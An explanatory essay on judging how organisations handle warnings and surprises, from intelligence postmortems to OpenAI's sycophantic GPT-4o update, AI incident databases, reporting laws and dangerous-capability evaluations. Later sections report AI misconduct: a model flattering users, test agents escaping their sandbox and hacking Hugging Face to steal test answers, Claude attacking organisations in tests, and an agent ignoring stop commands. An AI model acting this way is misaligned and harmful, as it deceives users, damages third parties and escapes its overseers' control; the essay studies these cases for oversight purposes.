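If a body issues hundreds of forecasts, auditors can judge it by its scores. After a single surprise, such as a revolution or a faulty AI release, there may be no comparable record to score, so investigators have to work out what the people involved could have known at the time and what each should have done about it. In the framework Ikani and colleagues designed for this, investigators first describe who was surprised and how badly. They then judge the warners by three criteria and the decision-makers by three others, and adjust for the circumstances.

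### Six criteria

Investigators start with how accurate the warnings were, because decision-makers who received a largely correct assessment have little excuse for being surprised. They should also look at how analysts reached their conclusions, since an analyst may overestimate one risk, underestimate another and still be right because the errors cancel out. Finally, they should consider how predictable the subject was. A surprise attack is harder to foresee than a wave of migration, which analysts can estimate from more reliable evidence.

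Analysts who wait for more signs usually make better judgements, but a warning has to arrive while useful responses are still possible. Aid that addresses the causes of a conflict takes a long time to work, and governments need time to find peacekeepers and release them from other duties. A warning two weeks before a war may leave time to evacuate an embassy but not to send peacekeepers.

A warning should also be convincing, which means clear, specific, from a credible source and suited to what the reader already knows and can do. In 1961, an assessment gave the American-backed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs a "fair chance", meaning odds of about one in three, but decision-makers took it to mean that success was likely. Ikani and colleagues add that warners must not exaggerate their confidence to be more persuasive, as the CIA director George Tenet did when he called the case for Iraq's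 weapons a "slam dunk". Investigators should therefore check that an honest warning could have been more persuasive before they fault a warner for failing to persuade.

Decision-makers should give warnings due attention. They always receive more analysis than they can read, and investigators can partly forgive them for putting today's crisis ahead of a distant and uncertain one. Decision-makers have less excuse if the warning came in a personal briefing, had wide support among analysts, or answered a question they had asked.

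Leaders should also be open to claims that contradict their beliefs. Javier Solana, a former head of EU foreign policy, sought out dissenting views from officials and experts. Other leaders let close advisers filter out such views, or intimidate the people who hold them. This also affects how to judge the warners, because an analyst who expects punishment has a reason to warn vaguely or too late.

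Finally, decision-makers should accept sound analysis of a threat, but they are free not to act on it. A minister who says "I believe you, but we can't afford to prevent it" has met this criterion. Ministers can also reasonably reject an assessment because they know the foreign leader personally or because the source has a known bias. They are at fault if they reject it out of laziness, to avoid admitting an earlier mistake, or because they hope the harm will not come and their policy can continue.

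### Circumstances that change the standard

Ikani and colleagues sort the circumstances into three groups. One is the difficulty of the case, which depends on how sharply events broke with the past, how fast they moved, how well an adversary hid its plans and how credible the sources were. For example, in 2008 Western governments hesitated to believe Georgia's warnings about Russia's intentions because Georgia had a reputation for raising false alarms.

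Another group is the capabilities people already had, including expert staff, good sources and the means to respond. After the Ukraine crisis, many European countries regretted how few Russian speakers and Russia specialists they had kept since the Cold War. The last group is political circumstances, such as a change of government or a politician who gains from exaggerating or playing down the threat. When Russia seized Crimea, European governments were also dealing with the eurozone crisis and the aftermath of the Arab uprisings. A busy government still has to reserve some staff and time for looking ahead.

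A missing capability can excuse the person who lacked it and still be someone else's fault. If an analyst missed something because nobody in the office read Russian, the fault may lie with whoever stopped hiring Russian speakers ten years earlier. In *Why Intelligence Fails*, Jervis (2010) similarly distinguishes what an agency could have collected with the means it had from what it could have collected if earlier decisions had been different.

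In *What lessons to learn for intelligence production and use*, Meyer, Michaels and colleagues (2021) applied the framework to Germany and asked how far the country's surprises were "condonable". They listed the difficulties of each case separately from performance problems. For the rise of Islamic State, the difficulties included having almost no local contacts in Syria, and the performance problems included a shortage of staff who spoke Arabic.

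For Ukraine, however, almost the same fact is listed as both a difficulty and a performance problem. One difficulty was relying on other EU countries whose record and interests could make them look biased, and one performance problem was a tendency to discount warnings from countries such as Poland and Sweden without discussing them. Analysts face a real difficulty if they have no way to check a source that looks biased, but they are at fault if they could check it and don't. Investigators therefore have to find out whether anyone tried to check.

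### Two surprises in Brussels

*The underlying causes of strategic surprise in EU foreign policy* (Ikani and Meyer, 2022) is a postmortem of two events that surprised the European Union. The Arab uprisings began in Tunisia in December 2010 and soon spread to Egypt. The Ukraine crisis began in November 2013, when President Viktor Yanukovych refused to sign an agreement with the EU, and led to Russia's annexation of Crimea. Ikani and Meyer interviewed 55 officials and tested five possible causes that the EU could have done something about.

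| Possible cause | Arab uprisings | Ukraine |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on the EU's ability to collect intelligence | No role | Limited role |
| Fragmented institutions | Moderate role | Large role |
| A culture that discouraged unwelcome warnings | Large role | Large role |
| Member states' political interference in analysis | Large role | Large role |
| Blind spots caused by shared liberal values | No role | Moderate role |

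The United States and Britain foresaw these events no better than the EU, even though they have the spies and phone intercepts whose absence earlier scholars had often blamed for the EU's surprise. At least some of the EU's warners were early and accurate. Its intelligence analysis centre, INTCEN, described a possible wave of Middle Eastern uprisings three years before it happened. In late 2013, INTCEN also judged that Yanukovych could well back out of the agreement and that large protests would follow if he did.

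They were less convincing. The INTCEN paper on the Middle East had "worst case scenarios" in its title, which suggested that the events were improbable, and it went to few readers. Most INTCEN reports were classified, and the EU's missions in the Middle East and North Africa had no secure rooms for reading them.

Most of the evidence counts against senior officials and member states. In late 2010, diplomats in Tunis sent increasingly worried messages that the regime would not last, but one official recalled that people in Brussels "were not listening". The same official described strong pressure to soften a warning about Tunisia and learned to "sandwich" bad news between positive messages. Another said a superior asked him to withdraw an outspoken report on Ukraine so that Brussels could claim never to have received it. Member states sometimes had countries removed from draft lists of places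 at risk.

Ikani and Meyer could not verify these stories, and the people who told them had an interest in having been right. To limit this bias, they interviewed people of different ranks, locations and political views, and they argue that so many similar accounts point to a real problem with the culture. But both cases are surprises. If Brussels was just as hostile to bad news before crises that it did foresee, then hostility explains much less than the table suggests. To find out, someone would have to study warnings that got through.

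### Errors that survive good work

Jervis points out that people use "intelligence failure" in two senses. An estimate may fail to match what happened, or the work behind it may fall short of what one can reasonably expect. People tend to infer from a wrong answer that the methods were bad, but sometimes the conclusion that the evidence best supports is false. Ikani and colleagues describe Jervis's distinction as "type 1" errors, which happen despite a sound process, versus "type 2" errors, which a better process would have avoided. Statisticians use the same labels for false alarms and misses, so it is safer for an inquiry to describe the errors in words.

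Jervis formed his views partly while investigating a failure for the CIA. In November 1977 the agency reported "no serious domestic threat or political opposition to the Shah's rule" in Iran. Just over a year later, a revolution overthrew the Shah. Devlin and Jervis examined the failure in *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis mid-1977* (1979), which Jervis's book reprints.

Several facts count in the analysts' favour. Devlin and Jervis could think of no other recent case in which a mass uprising had overthrown a regime whose large security forces were united behind it, or in which unarmed crowds had kept returning after soldiers shot at them. American estimates from around 1960 were that the Shah would probably not survive, but he was still in power fifteen years later. The opposition also grew slowly, with lulls, so people who read the reports every day adjusted to each small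 change. An analyst who had seen no reports between autumn 1977 and the next summer would have been amazed. The National Security Archive (2019) adds that Washington had other priorities until very late, such as arms control talks with the Soviet Union.

But few of the usual excuses applied. The United States had been closely involved in Iran for decades, the CIA's senior political analyst knew the language and culture extremely well, and no adversary was hiding a plan. The agency also had months to reconsider. It knew little about the opposition because American officials mostly avoided opposition members for fear of angering the Shah. Jervis and his co-author saw that the problem was circular. Officials gave Iranian politics a low priority because they thought the country was stable, and so they learned little that could have made them doubt it.

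A better process could have broken that circle by having someone ask what they would expect to see if the Shah were in danger, and whether anyone was looking for it. A British review of the same crisis found that the embassy in Tehran had also been too close to the regime. According to Ikani's *What three crises can teach us*, European agencies made similar mistakes in North Africa before 2011. They had less excuse, because the British review was already three decades old.

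Jervis thinks that correcting the errors over Iran and Iraq would have made the analysts less certain but would not have changed their main conclusions. This suggests that any inquiry can test how much the faults mattered by correcting each one on paper and seeing what estimate results. Suppose that analysts gave the Shah a 5% chance of falling within a year, and that without their mistakes they would have said 20%. They would still have expected him to survive, but a precaution costing a tenth of the loss it would avoid is worth taking at 20% and not at 5%. In that case the mistakes mattered, even though better analysts would also have been surprised.

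Investigators should be equally careful about praising the people who were right. The few who thought the Shah was in serious trouble had mostly considered him weak for years, and Jervis suspected they had wrongly predicted his fall before.

### Accountability for process and for results

Organisations can hold analysts accountable for how they work or for whether they are right. *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) sets out the arguments for each. Judging how analysts work avoids blaming them for outcomes they could not control, which is unfair and demoralising. But official procedures can turn into empty rituals, and analysts who answer only for results are free to find better methods.

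After a famous failure, critics usually judge an agency by that one result. They accused American agencies of missing the connections between clues before the attacks of 11 September 2001, then of reading too much into the evidence on Iraq's weapons. *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2011) calls this "accountability ping-pong". If an agency warns more readily after a miss, or less readily after a false alarm, critics soon make the opposite complaint.

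Verdicts on individual decisions can reverse in the same way. Critics faulted the CIA for staying out of SIPRNet, a network for sharing secrets between agencies, because it seemed to be ignoring the lessons of 2001. In 2010 a soldier in Iraq copied thousands of documents from SIPRNet for WikiLeaks, and the CIA's decision then looked wise, even though the arguments for and against joining had not changed.

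People can game both kinds of accountability. Those held accountable for results can choose easy questions, count their errors as "almost right" or "just off on timing", and keep useful information from colleagues who compete with them. At the food company Heinz, division managers received bonuses only if earnings rose each year, so they changed the timing of shipments and paid for services in advance. Analysts can also word a forecast so that nothing could prove it wrong. In an example Tetlock and Mellers invented, an analyst predicts that North Korea will quite likely continue its threats, but adds that a new leader raises the possibility of sharp changes in either direction. The analyst could claim success after a war, a peace deal or no change at all.

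Analysts judged on their process can complete every form and have friendly colleagues review the result. They may put more effort into looking rigorous than into understanding the world. Supervisors may also rate an analyst's method more highly when they agree with the conclusion. In 2011 Tetlock and Mellers knew of no evidence that the structured techniques that American agencies taught all their trainees improved anyone's judgement. Investigators should therefore ask both whether analysts followed a procedure and whether it ever changed a conclusion.

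In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*, Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to be held accountable for their process, their results, both or neither, and gave them up to 137 questions about world events over ten months. The results group was more accurate than the process group, and the gap grew over time. The process group shared knowledge more usefully with others. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than the process group and better at sharing knowledge than the results group.

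These forecasters worked on many questions that were settled within months, so they could learn from their mistakes. People who warn of rare disasters have far fewer chances to do so, and an inquiry into one surprise has only one result to examine. It therefore makes sense to judge a single miss by the process that led to it, and to use results when there is a long record.

### A procedure for the inquiry

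1. **Freeze the record.** Investigators collect the documents that existed just before the event and note when each one arrived and who read it. They should read them in that order, together with the unrelated papers that reached the same desk. Devlin and Jervis warn that a reviewer can read the whole file in a sensible order, while the analyst received it in fragments and had deadlines to meet. Interviews come later, because memories will have changed.
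2. **List the signals that pointed the other way.** The person who does this should not be the one who lists the warning signs. In Iran the list would include the lulls in the protests, the demonstrations that never took place and an army that stayed loyal until late in 1978.
3. **Have some reviewers judge without knowing the outcome.** They state how likely they think the harm is and what they would do next. A second group receives the same file and learns the ending. If the second group is much harsher, the difference shows roughly how much of the blame comes from hindsight.
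4. **Compare the case with similar ones in which nothing happened.** The CIA rarely carried out postmortems, and those it did concerned failures to predict trouble. Devlin and Jervis recommended studying false alarms and successes too, to find out whether the same faults were present.
5. **Judge each person on what reached them.** Investigators apply the criteria to the warners and decision-makers separately, adjust for the circumstances, and then ask what would have changed if each fault had been absent.

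Investigators may use the outcome once the blind reviewers have answered, because it can still help establish what people knew. The whole procedure takes a lot of work, so the first two steps may be enough for a minor miss.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model that most people then used in ChatGPT. The updated model turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive acts. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company saw the problem by 27 April, changed the model's instructions that night and began restoring the old version the next day. It published a fuller postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May.

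Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran its standard tests of the model's abilities and behaviour, and the results generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the update. Some expert testers who talked to the model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. They were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI had to choose between the good results and the testers' unease, and it released the update.

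The testers gave a fairly good warning. They noticed that something was wrong and said so before the decision, so the warning was timely and partly accurate. It was not very convincing, because "slightly off" doesn't describe a harm or how likely it is. But their job was to report how the model felt to use, and nobody had given them a specific test for sycophancy.

The people who designed the review have a weaker defence. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, its published rules for model behaviour explicitly discouraged it, and its researchers were already studying related problems such as emotional reliance. Yet the review before release had no test for sycophancy. The review was difficult because several changes that had each looked beneficial may have caused the problem in combination, and people had only recently begun to use ChatGPT so much for personal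 advice. But OpenAI was testing its own model, with no adversary hiding anything, and could have built the missing test. By Jervis's distinction, this was probably an error that a better process could have avoided.

The decision-makers considered the testers' unease before the release, but it is harder to judge whether they gave it enough weight. A week later, OpenAI called the release "the wrong call", but by then it knew the result. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, thought the biggest mistake was to let the tests and the user trial overrule the experts.

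A stronger argument against the decision does not depend on hindsight. People often like being flattered, so one could expect a sycophantic model to do well in a user trial. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it measured success in its trials with the same kind of ratings. The good trial result was therefore very weak evidence that the model was not sycophantic, and someone could have worked this out before the release. The decision-makers could have asked the testers what felt wrong and spent a few days checking.

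How serious the mistake was depends on how often the testers had also been uneasy about updates that proved harmless. Suppose a company has released 50 updates, 5 of which turned out badly, and testers had been uneasy about 4 of those 5. If they had also been uneasy about 5 of the 45 harmless updates, their unease meant a 44% chance of trouble (4 in 9), which would easily justify a short delay. If they had been uneasy about 36 of the harmless ones, it meant a 10% chance (4 in 40), the same as for any update. OpenAI did not give these figures in its postmortem. An outside investigator would need them, along with the testers' original notes and a record of the launch decision.

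OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even when the only evidence is a tester's impression and the measured results look good. The new tests should help it tell good updates from bad ones. Blocking releases on weaker evidence mainly makes it quicker to raise an alarm, as agencies are after a miss. That extra caution may well be right for a product with so many users, but OpenAI can find out only if it also counts the blocked updates that prove harmless.

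## Judging AI incident monitoring

An inquiry into an event like OpenAI's withdrawn update starts with something already public, but people who run an AI incident monitor first have to find the events. Most rely on journalists to find them, though a few governments have begun requiring companies to report incidents.

### From news story to entry

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other public document, and people who are unsure whether an event qualifies are asked to submit it anyway. Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) gives the editors five tests. There must be a specific event, an identifiable AI system, harm or a near miss, and at least one source that supports the essentials. The system must also have helped cause the event, meaning the harm probably would not have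 happened in much the same way without it.

If the database already covers the event, the editor attaches the new document to the existing entry, even if the document is about a lawsuit filed two years later. If not, the editor creates a numbered entry with a title, a description of about 500 characters, and tags for who built the system, who used it and who was harmed. The editors record allegations without judging whether they are true, so many titles contain the word "reportedly".

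The guide's narrow definition of a near miss includes cases where a robot behaves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually excludes cases where the robot detects its own fault and shuts down. Editors normally leave out forecasts, errors that never get beyond testing, and security demonstrations that harm nobody, though they can file a known danger separately as an "issue".

*Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) reviewed a collection of just over 750 incidents. The numbering had reached 1618 by the end of July 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026).

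The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, runs a largely automated monitor of AI incidents and hazards. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the steps. A commercial service groups more than 150,000 news articles a day into events and passes on those that mention AI. One language model discards events that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, which caused actual harm, and hazards, which could plausibly lead to it. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the majority label. Another model writes a summary and compares it with the ten most similar entries to check whether the event is already recorded.

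On 5 December 2026, the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* held about 19,660 entries, roughly twelve times the AIID's summer figure. Its methodology page gives the rate of new entries as about 10 a day in one place and 30 in another. The total was about 18,100 in early October, so it grew by about 25 entries a day between then and 5 December.

Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) charts figures from the AI Incident Database (AIID) and warns that the counts for past years keep changing. The AIID's *Scalable AI Incident Classification* describes a tool that uses a language model to sort the database's entries into categories. Such tools can make the entries easier to compare, but they cannot add incidents that no journalist covered.

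### What companies have to report

Reporting laws could fill that gap, because companies know about incidents that reporters never hear of. Three of them matter most for advanced AI.

| Law | Position in December 2026 | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | 15 days, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |
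| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | In force, and enforceable since 2 August 2026 | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for serious cybersecurity breaches |
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | Postponed to December 2027 and August 2028 | 15 days |

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) compares most of these rules. The two-day and five-day limits come from a voluntary EU code of practice, which developers can use to show that they comply with the binding duty in the Act. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, so the makers of these systems do not yet have to report serious incidents under the Act.

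The laws had an early test in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, an article for the San Francisco news site Mission Local, that the agents were trying to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test. About 1,200 of them found a shared message board, and 700 joined the attack. Yet an official from California's emergency office told a hearing in August that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

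The threshold is high because the law mostly covers harm that is already severe. According to the California State Assembly's analysis of the bill, a "critical safety incident" includes tampering with or stealing a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, but only if somebody dies or is injured as a result. Another category requires harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, from a single incident. A further category covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls. LawAI, a legal research institute, thinks it is "far from clear" whether California's law or similar laws in New York and Illinois required a report of the breach.

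Cal OES, the emergency office, can hardly be blamed for missing a report it believed no one had to file. The people who wrote the reporting threshold are more at fault, because near misses are the most useful events a warning system can collect, and by definition they have not yet killed anyone. The threshold's writers did provide one other channel, through which large developers send Cal OES summaries of their own assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, normally every three months. But a summary may arrive long after an escape.

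California may soon change its rules on AI incident reporting. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) reports that the governor ordered state agencies in September to recommend ways of expanding it. OpenAI now favours a stricter law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

Hennis (2026) notes in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* that the EU's AI Act may not have required OpenAI's report. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the European Commission is preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and of Anthropic, whose Claude model attacked three organisations during tests. The Commission says it has only asked for information and is assessing the replies. Fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. Lawyers question whether the Act applies,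 because it exempts research and both companies were testing their models at the time.

The investigations may be justified, but they show why companies hesitate to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed what had happened. A company that kept quiet about a similar incident would face no questions until somebody found out. Under the EU code, a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, and SB 53 exempts reports from public records requests, but neither rule stops a regulator from using a report to open a case.

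### Counts without a denominator

Suppose chatbot A appears in 50 incidents and chatbot B in 5. If A has 500 million users and B has 5 million, B has ten times as many incidents per user. Neither monitor counts how often people use each system, so neither can calculate such a rate. The AIID's guide warns researchers not to treat its incident counts as safety rates without a defensible figure to divide them by.

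The number of recorded AI incidents can rise while the number of actual incidents falls. In a hypothetical case, 1,000 incidents happen in one year and newspapers report 100 of them. The next year only 800 happen, but newspapers report 160 because editors have become interested in the subject. A database built from news reports would show a 60% increase, even though incidents fell by 20%.

Part of a recent rise in AI Incident Database (AIID) entries came from a targeted search. The database added 108 entries between November 2025 and January 2026, according to Atherton's winter roundup, and 148 between May and July 2026, a 37% rise. At least 15 of the summer entries concern Kosovo, where Atherton had noticed reports of faked election videos and then searched back through the local press. Without those 15, the rise would have been 23%, and other searches may account for some of the rest. Atherton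 says that such clusters do not measure how often harms occur.

The OECD reports that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. This share doesn't measure the rate of harm, because it could also fall if journalists wrote more about AI companies' profits.

### How much the monitors miss

Public health officials have the same problem with disease, because recorded cases go up when doctors test more people. In 2001, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention published guidelines for evaluating the systems that count these cases. Several of the qualities in the guidelines are also useful for judging AI monitors, including sensitivity, the share of real events that a system detects. According to the guidelines, a system with low sensitivity can still track a trend if its sensitivity stays about the same over time. AI monitors do not yet meet that condition, as the search in Kosovo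 shows.

Nobody can measure sensitivity directly without knowing how many incidents happened. Biologists have the same problem when counting fish in a lake. They mark and release one catch, then see what share of a second catch is marked. Epidemiologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many patients are missing from their records.

The numbers here are invented. List A has 300 incidents, list B has 200, and 60 appear on both. List A therefore contains 60 of the 200 incidents on list B, or 30%. If list B is a fair sample of all incidents, list A should contain about 30% of those too, so the total is 300 ÷ 0.3 = 1,000. The usual formula gives the same answer:

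Estimated total = (incidents on A × incidents on B) ÷ incidents on both = 300 × 200 ÷ 60 = 1,000

The two lists together contain 440 different incidents (300 + 200 − 60). If the total is about 1,000, about 560 are missing from both. Allowing only for chance, a rough 95% range for the total is about 800 to 1,200.

The method assumes that the lists are independent, so that being on one does not make an incident more likely to be on the other. Two lists compiled from the same news break this assumption. Suppose that 4,000 incidents happened and newspapers covered 1,000. List A picks up 30% of the covered incidents and list B picks up 20%, each at random. They will share 6% of the 1,000, which is 60. The formula again gives 1,000, which is the number of incidents in the news. It misses the other 3,000 because they had no chance of getting onto either list.

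Famous cases lower the estimate further, because both sets of editors are likely to include them. Missed matches raise it. If 20 of the 60 shared incidents go unrecognised because their titles are too different, the overlap appears to be 40 and the estimate rises to 1,500.

A better second list would come from somewhere other than the news, such as insurance claims, hospital records or reports that companies must file. The OECD plans to add court rulings and regulators' decisions, though newspapers cover many of those too. Outsiders cannot compare the AIID with the reports filed under SB 53, because those reports are confidential. California's emergency office could compare them and publish the size of the overlap without naming any company.

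### False alerts, delays and blind spots

Another criterion in the guidelines is the share of reported cases that are real. On 5 December, the first 17 entries on the OECD's list were 6 incidents and 11 hazards. Three of the hazards were warnings about AI from the investor Jaan Tallinn, Bill Gates and the head of Britain's foreign intelligence service. Another was a precaution by the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, which was setting up a fund to protect against AI-driven attacks on encryption. Two entries seem to describe the same fall in the price of Bitcoin.

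By the AIID's stricter tests, perhaps three of the 17 describe a specific harm or near miss: a pupil in South Korea who cheated in exams, a Taiwanese romance scam that bank staff and police stopped, and a Vietnamese fabric seller accused of copying a designer's work. Some of the others report real harm, such as fraud across Brazil, but no particular event. This is a tiny sample from two days, but it shows that some of the "nearly 20,000 AI incidents and hazards" are speeches.

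Collecting reports broadly is reasonable for a monitor meant to miss little, and its users can discard what they don't need. The duplicates are harder to defend, because the OECD knows one cause of them. Its system adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD acknowledges on its methodology page that later articles are likely to become separate entries. A weekly check for duplicates would probably remove many of them.

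The OECD's monitor does better than the AIID on timeliness, reversing their earlier order. The OECD's software processes events that are one to four days old, while the AIID can take years. Incidents 1471 to 1592 make up most of the AIID's summer batch. Of the 119 that have dates, 47 began before 2026. One is a wrongful arrest in Maryland in 2021. In another, from February 2023, Google's earthquake warning system for Android phones reportedly underestimated a huge earthquake in Turkey and failed to send urgent warnings to millions of people.

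Part of the delay between an incident and its entry in the AI Incident Database is outside the editors' control, because they cannot enter an incident before somebody reports it. The database publishes the time between each incident and its first news report. An auditor can subtract this from the total delay to see how long the editors took. Even then, if the editors found an old incident through a deliberate search, the late entry reflects their thoroughness as much as their slowness.

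Representativeness is how closely the recorded cases resemble the ones that happened. The AIID's guide says that wealthy countries, prominent companies and English-language reports are probably overrepresented, and that harms inside private organisations may be underrepresented. One editor's search added at least 15 incidents from Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Kosovo had just held an election, so the number may be unusually high, but similar searches in other small countries would probably find incidents that no monitor has recorded.

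### Repeated harms and new ones

A monitor can score well on all these tests and still be of little use if it records incidents too late. In January 2026, scammers sent a couple in St. Petersburg, Florida, an AI-generated image of their missing puppy and demanded money for a vet. In April, a family in Deltona, Florida, received much the same demand about their missing dog. Recording the first case promptly could have helped police or animal shelters warn owners before the second. The AI Incident Database (AIID) did not add either case until May or later.

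Even an entry published promptly helps only if people who can act on it read it. Researchers who use the monitors are easy to find. *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, for example, sorts the OECD's entries into 14 themes and tracks the attention each receives. It is much harder to show that a company changed a product, or a shelter warned an owner, because of an entry. An auditor could ask a sample of developers whether they had searched a database before their last release, and what they did differently as a result.

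A record of past harms is a poor guide to a harm that has never happened. The escape of OpenAI's agents had some precedent. In February 2026 an AI agent reportedly tried to delete the emails of Summer Yue, a director of AI alignment at Meta, despite her commands to stop. Someone who read about it could have concluded that agents sometimes ignore instructions, but could hardly have foreseen that hundreds of agents would organise an attack on another company. Evidence that might point to such a new harm often comes from laboratory tests, security demonstrations, or developers' own reports of newly found capabilities. Under its rules, the AIID excludes most of this evidence from its list of incidents.

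It would be unfair to blame an AI incident monitor for failing to foresee the first harm of its kind. Its editors have much less excuse if a third family loses money to a scam after two public reports of it. Cases where only a local newspaper or the company knew about the first harm fall in between. An inquiry then has to ask whether the editors could have found out about it with the staff they had, or whether somebody else had a duty to tell them.

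### Near misses in aviation

On 1 December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its way to Dulles airport near Washington and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a crew from another airline had misread the same approach in the same way and barely cleared the ground. That airline had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach the crew that crashed.

The United States set up the Aviation Safety Reporting System in 1976 so that such warnings would reach more people. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew send accounts of mistakes and close calls to the space agency NASA, which has no power to punish them. NASA receives about 100,000 reports in a typical recent year and removes names and other identifying details before it publishes anything. If a pilot broke a rule by accident and reported it within ten days, the aviation regulator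 will usually not fine the pilot or suspend the licence. This protection does not cover crimes or accidents, which other agencies investigate.

The most useful idea to copy is to have one body collect reports and another punish. SB 53 lacks this separation because the state can pass reports to other agencies and the attorney general can seek penalties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* gives the limit as $1 million per violation. An AI version should also accept cases in which a safeguard worked, which the AIID mostly leaves out. These cases show which dangers recur and how close they came to causing harm. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

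Other features of aviation reporting would be harder to transfer to AI. Pilots know what a near collision is, whereas the AI Incident Database has had to develop its rules case by case because nobody agrees on what counts as AI. Pilots also usually notice when something goes wrong, and their own safety is at stake, while a bank employee may never learn that a model wrongly rejected an applicant. Confidential reports would not solve the problem of the missing denominator either, because they don't show how often AI is used. Even aviation authorities, which know how many flights there are, cannot calculate how common a mistake is from voluntary reports.

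The largest obstacle to confidential reporting of AI incidents may be keeping the source anonymous. Thousands of pilots fly the same kind of aircraft, so NASA can describe a mistake without revealing who made it. Only a few companies build the most advanced AI models, so a report of 700 agents attacking another company would immediately identify its source. A confidential system would probably work better for the many hospitals, banks and law firms that use AI. A legal duty to report near misses, with a threshold well below 50 deaths, looks more promising for the few companies building the most advanced models.

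## Judging dangerous-capability evaluations

Dangerous-capability evaluations can warn of a harm that has never occurred, usually before the public can use the model, whereas an incident monitor can record a harm only once it has happened or nearly happened. But testers have to guess which harms to look for, and a model that fails to perform a dangerous task in a test may still be capable of harm.

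### From threat to decision

Shevlane and colleagues gave an early statement of the procedure in 2023. They wanted developers to assess both what a model can do and how prone it is to use its abilities harmfully. Their rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if it could cause extreme harm when misused or badly trained, even if nobody has seen it behave badly. The model need not provide everything required for an attack, because a criminal can hire people or use other software for the rest.

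Testers start from a threat model, which describes who might cause harm and how the AI would help them. One threat model in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers people with a basic technical education who want to make a known chemical or biological weapon. Another covers a well-funded team trying to develop a new one.

The company then defines the level of capability it considers dangerous. For new weapons, Anthropic's threshold is a model that could stand in for one of the few world-class specialists a team developing them would otherwise have to recruit. OpenAI uses two levels, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help.

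Nobody can safely test whether a model would help to start an epidemic, so testers use substitutes such as exam questions, practice networks and trials with volunteers. In July 2026, Anthropic reported five tests of Claude Opus 5's skill at cyberattacks, alongside outside testing by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Testers also have to do elicitation, which means getting a model to show the most it can do. They may give it software tools, let it reason for longer or let it attempt a task many times.

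The testers compare the results with the alert threshold, and somebody then decides whether to continue training or release the model. Anthropic no longer commits in advance to particular tests and scores, because it thinks the field is changing too fast. It relies instead on written arguments that draw on all the evidence. This stops a company from depending on a test that its models have outgrown, but it makes the decision harder to audit, because outsiders cannot check whether the company changed its passing mark if it never wrote one down.

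### How large the safety margin should be

Models improve between tests, so the alert threshold has to be lower than the dangerous level. Suppose a score of 70 is dangerous, scores have risen by at most 4 points a month, and tests are three months apart. The alert threshold should then be 12 points lower, at 58. At that rate, a model just under 58 stays below 70 until the next test. If the rise speeds up to 7 points a month, the same model could reach almost 79 before anyone tests it again.

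The company also needs time to respond. If safeguards take two months to build after an alert, the margin has to cover five months of progress, or 20 points, and the alert should be set at 50. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, thinks recent filters against weapons-related requests probably took teams of engineers months to develop (METR, 2026). A company that builds its safeguards before an alert can use a narrower margin and raise fewer false alarms.

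Real margins are much less exact. Anthropic's first policy called for a buffer large enough to cover a sixfold increase in scale. In October 2024, the company acknowledged that its tests in one domain had not been designed to establish this buffer (Anthropic, 2026). It could not predict with confidence how much room it had, so it used observation and rough predictions. It had also finished its latest evaluations three days late, and it extended the interval between evaluations from three months to six so that testers would not have to rush. That is a good reason, but in the example above, a six-month interval would double the margin needed from 12 points to 24.

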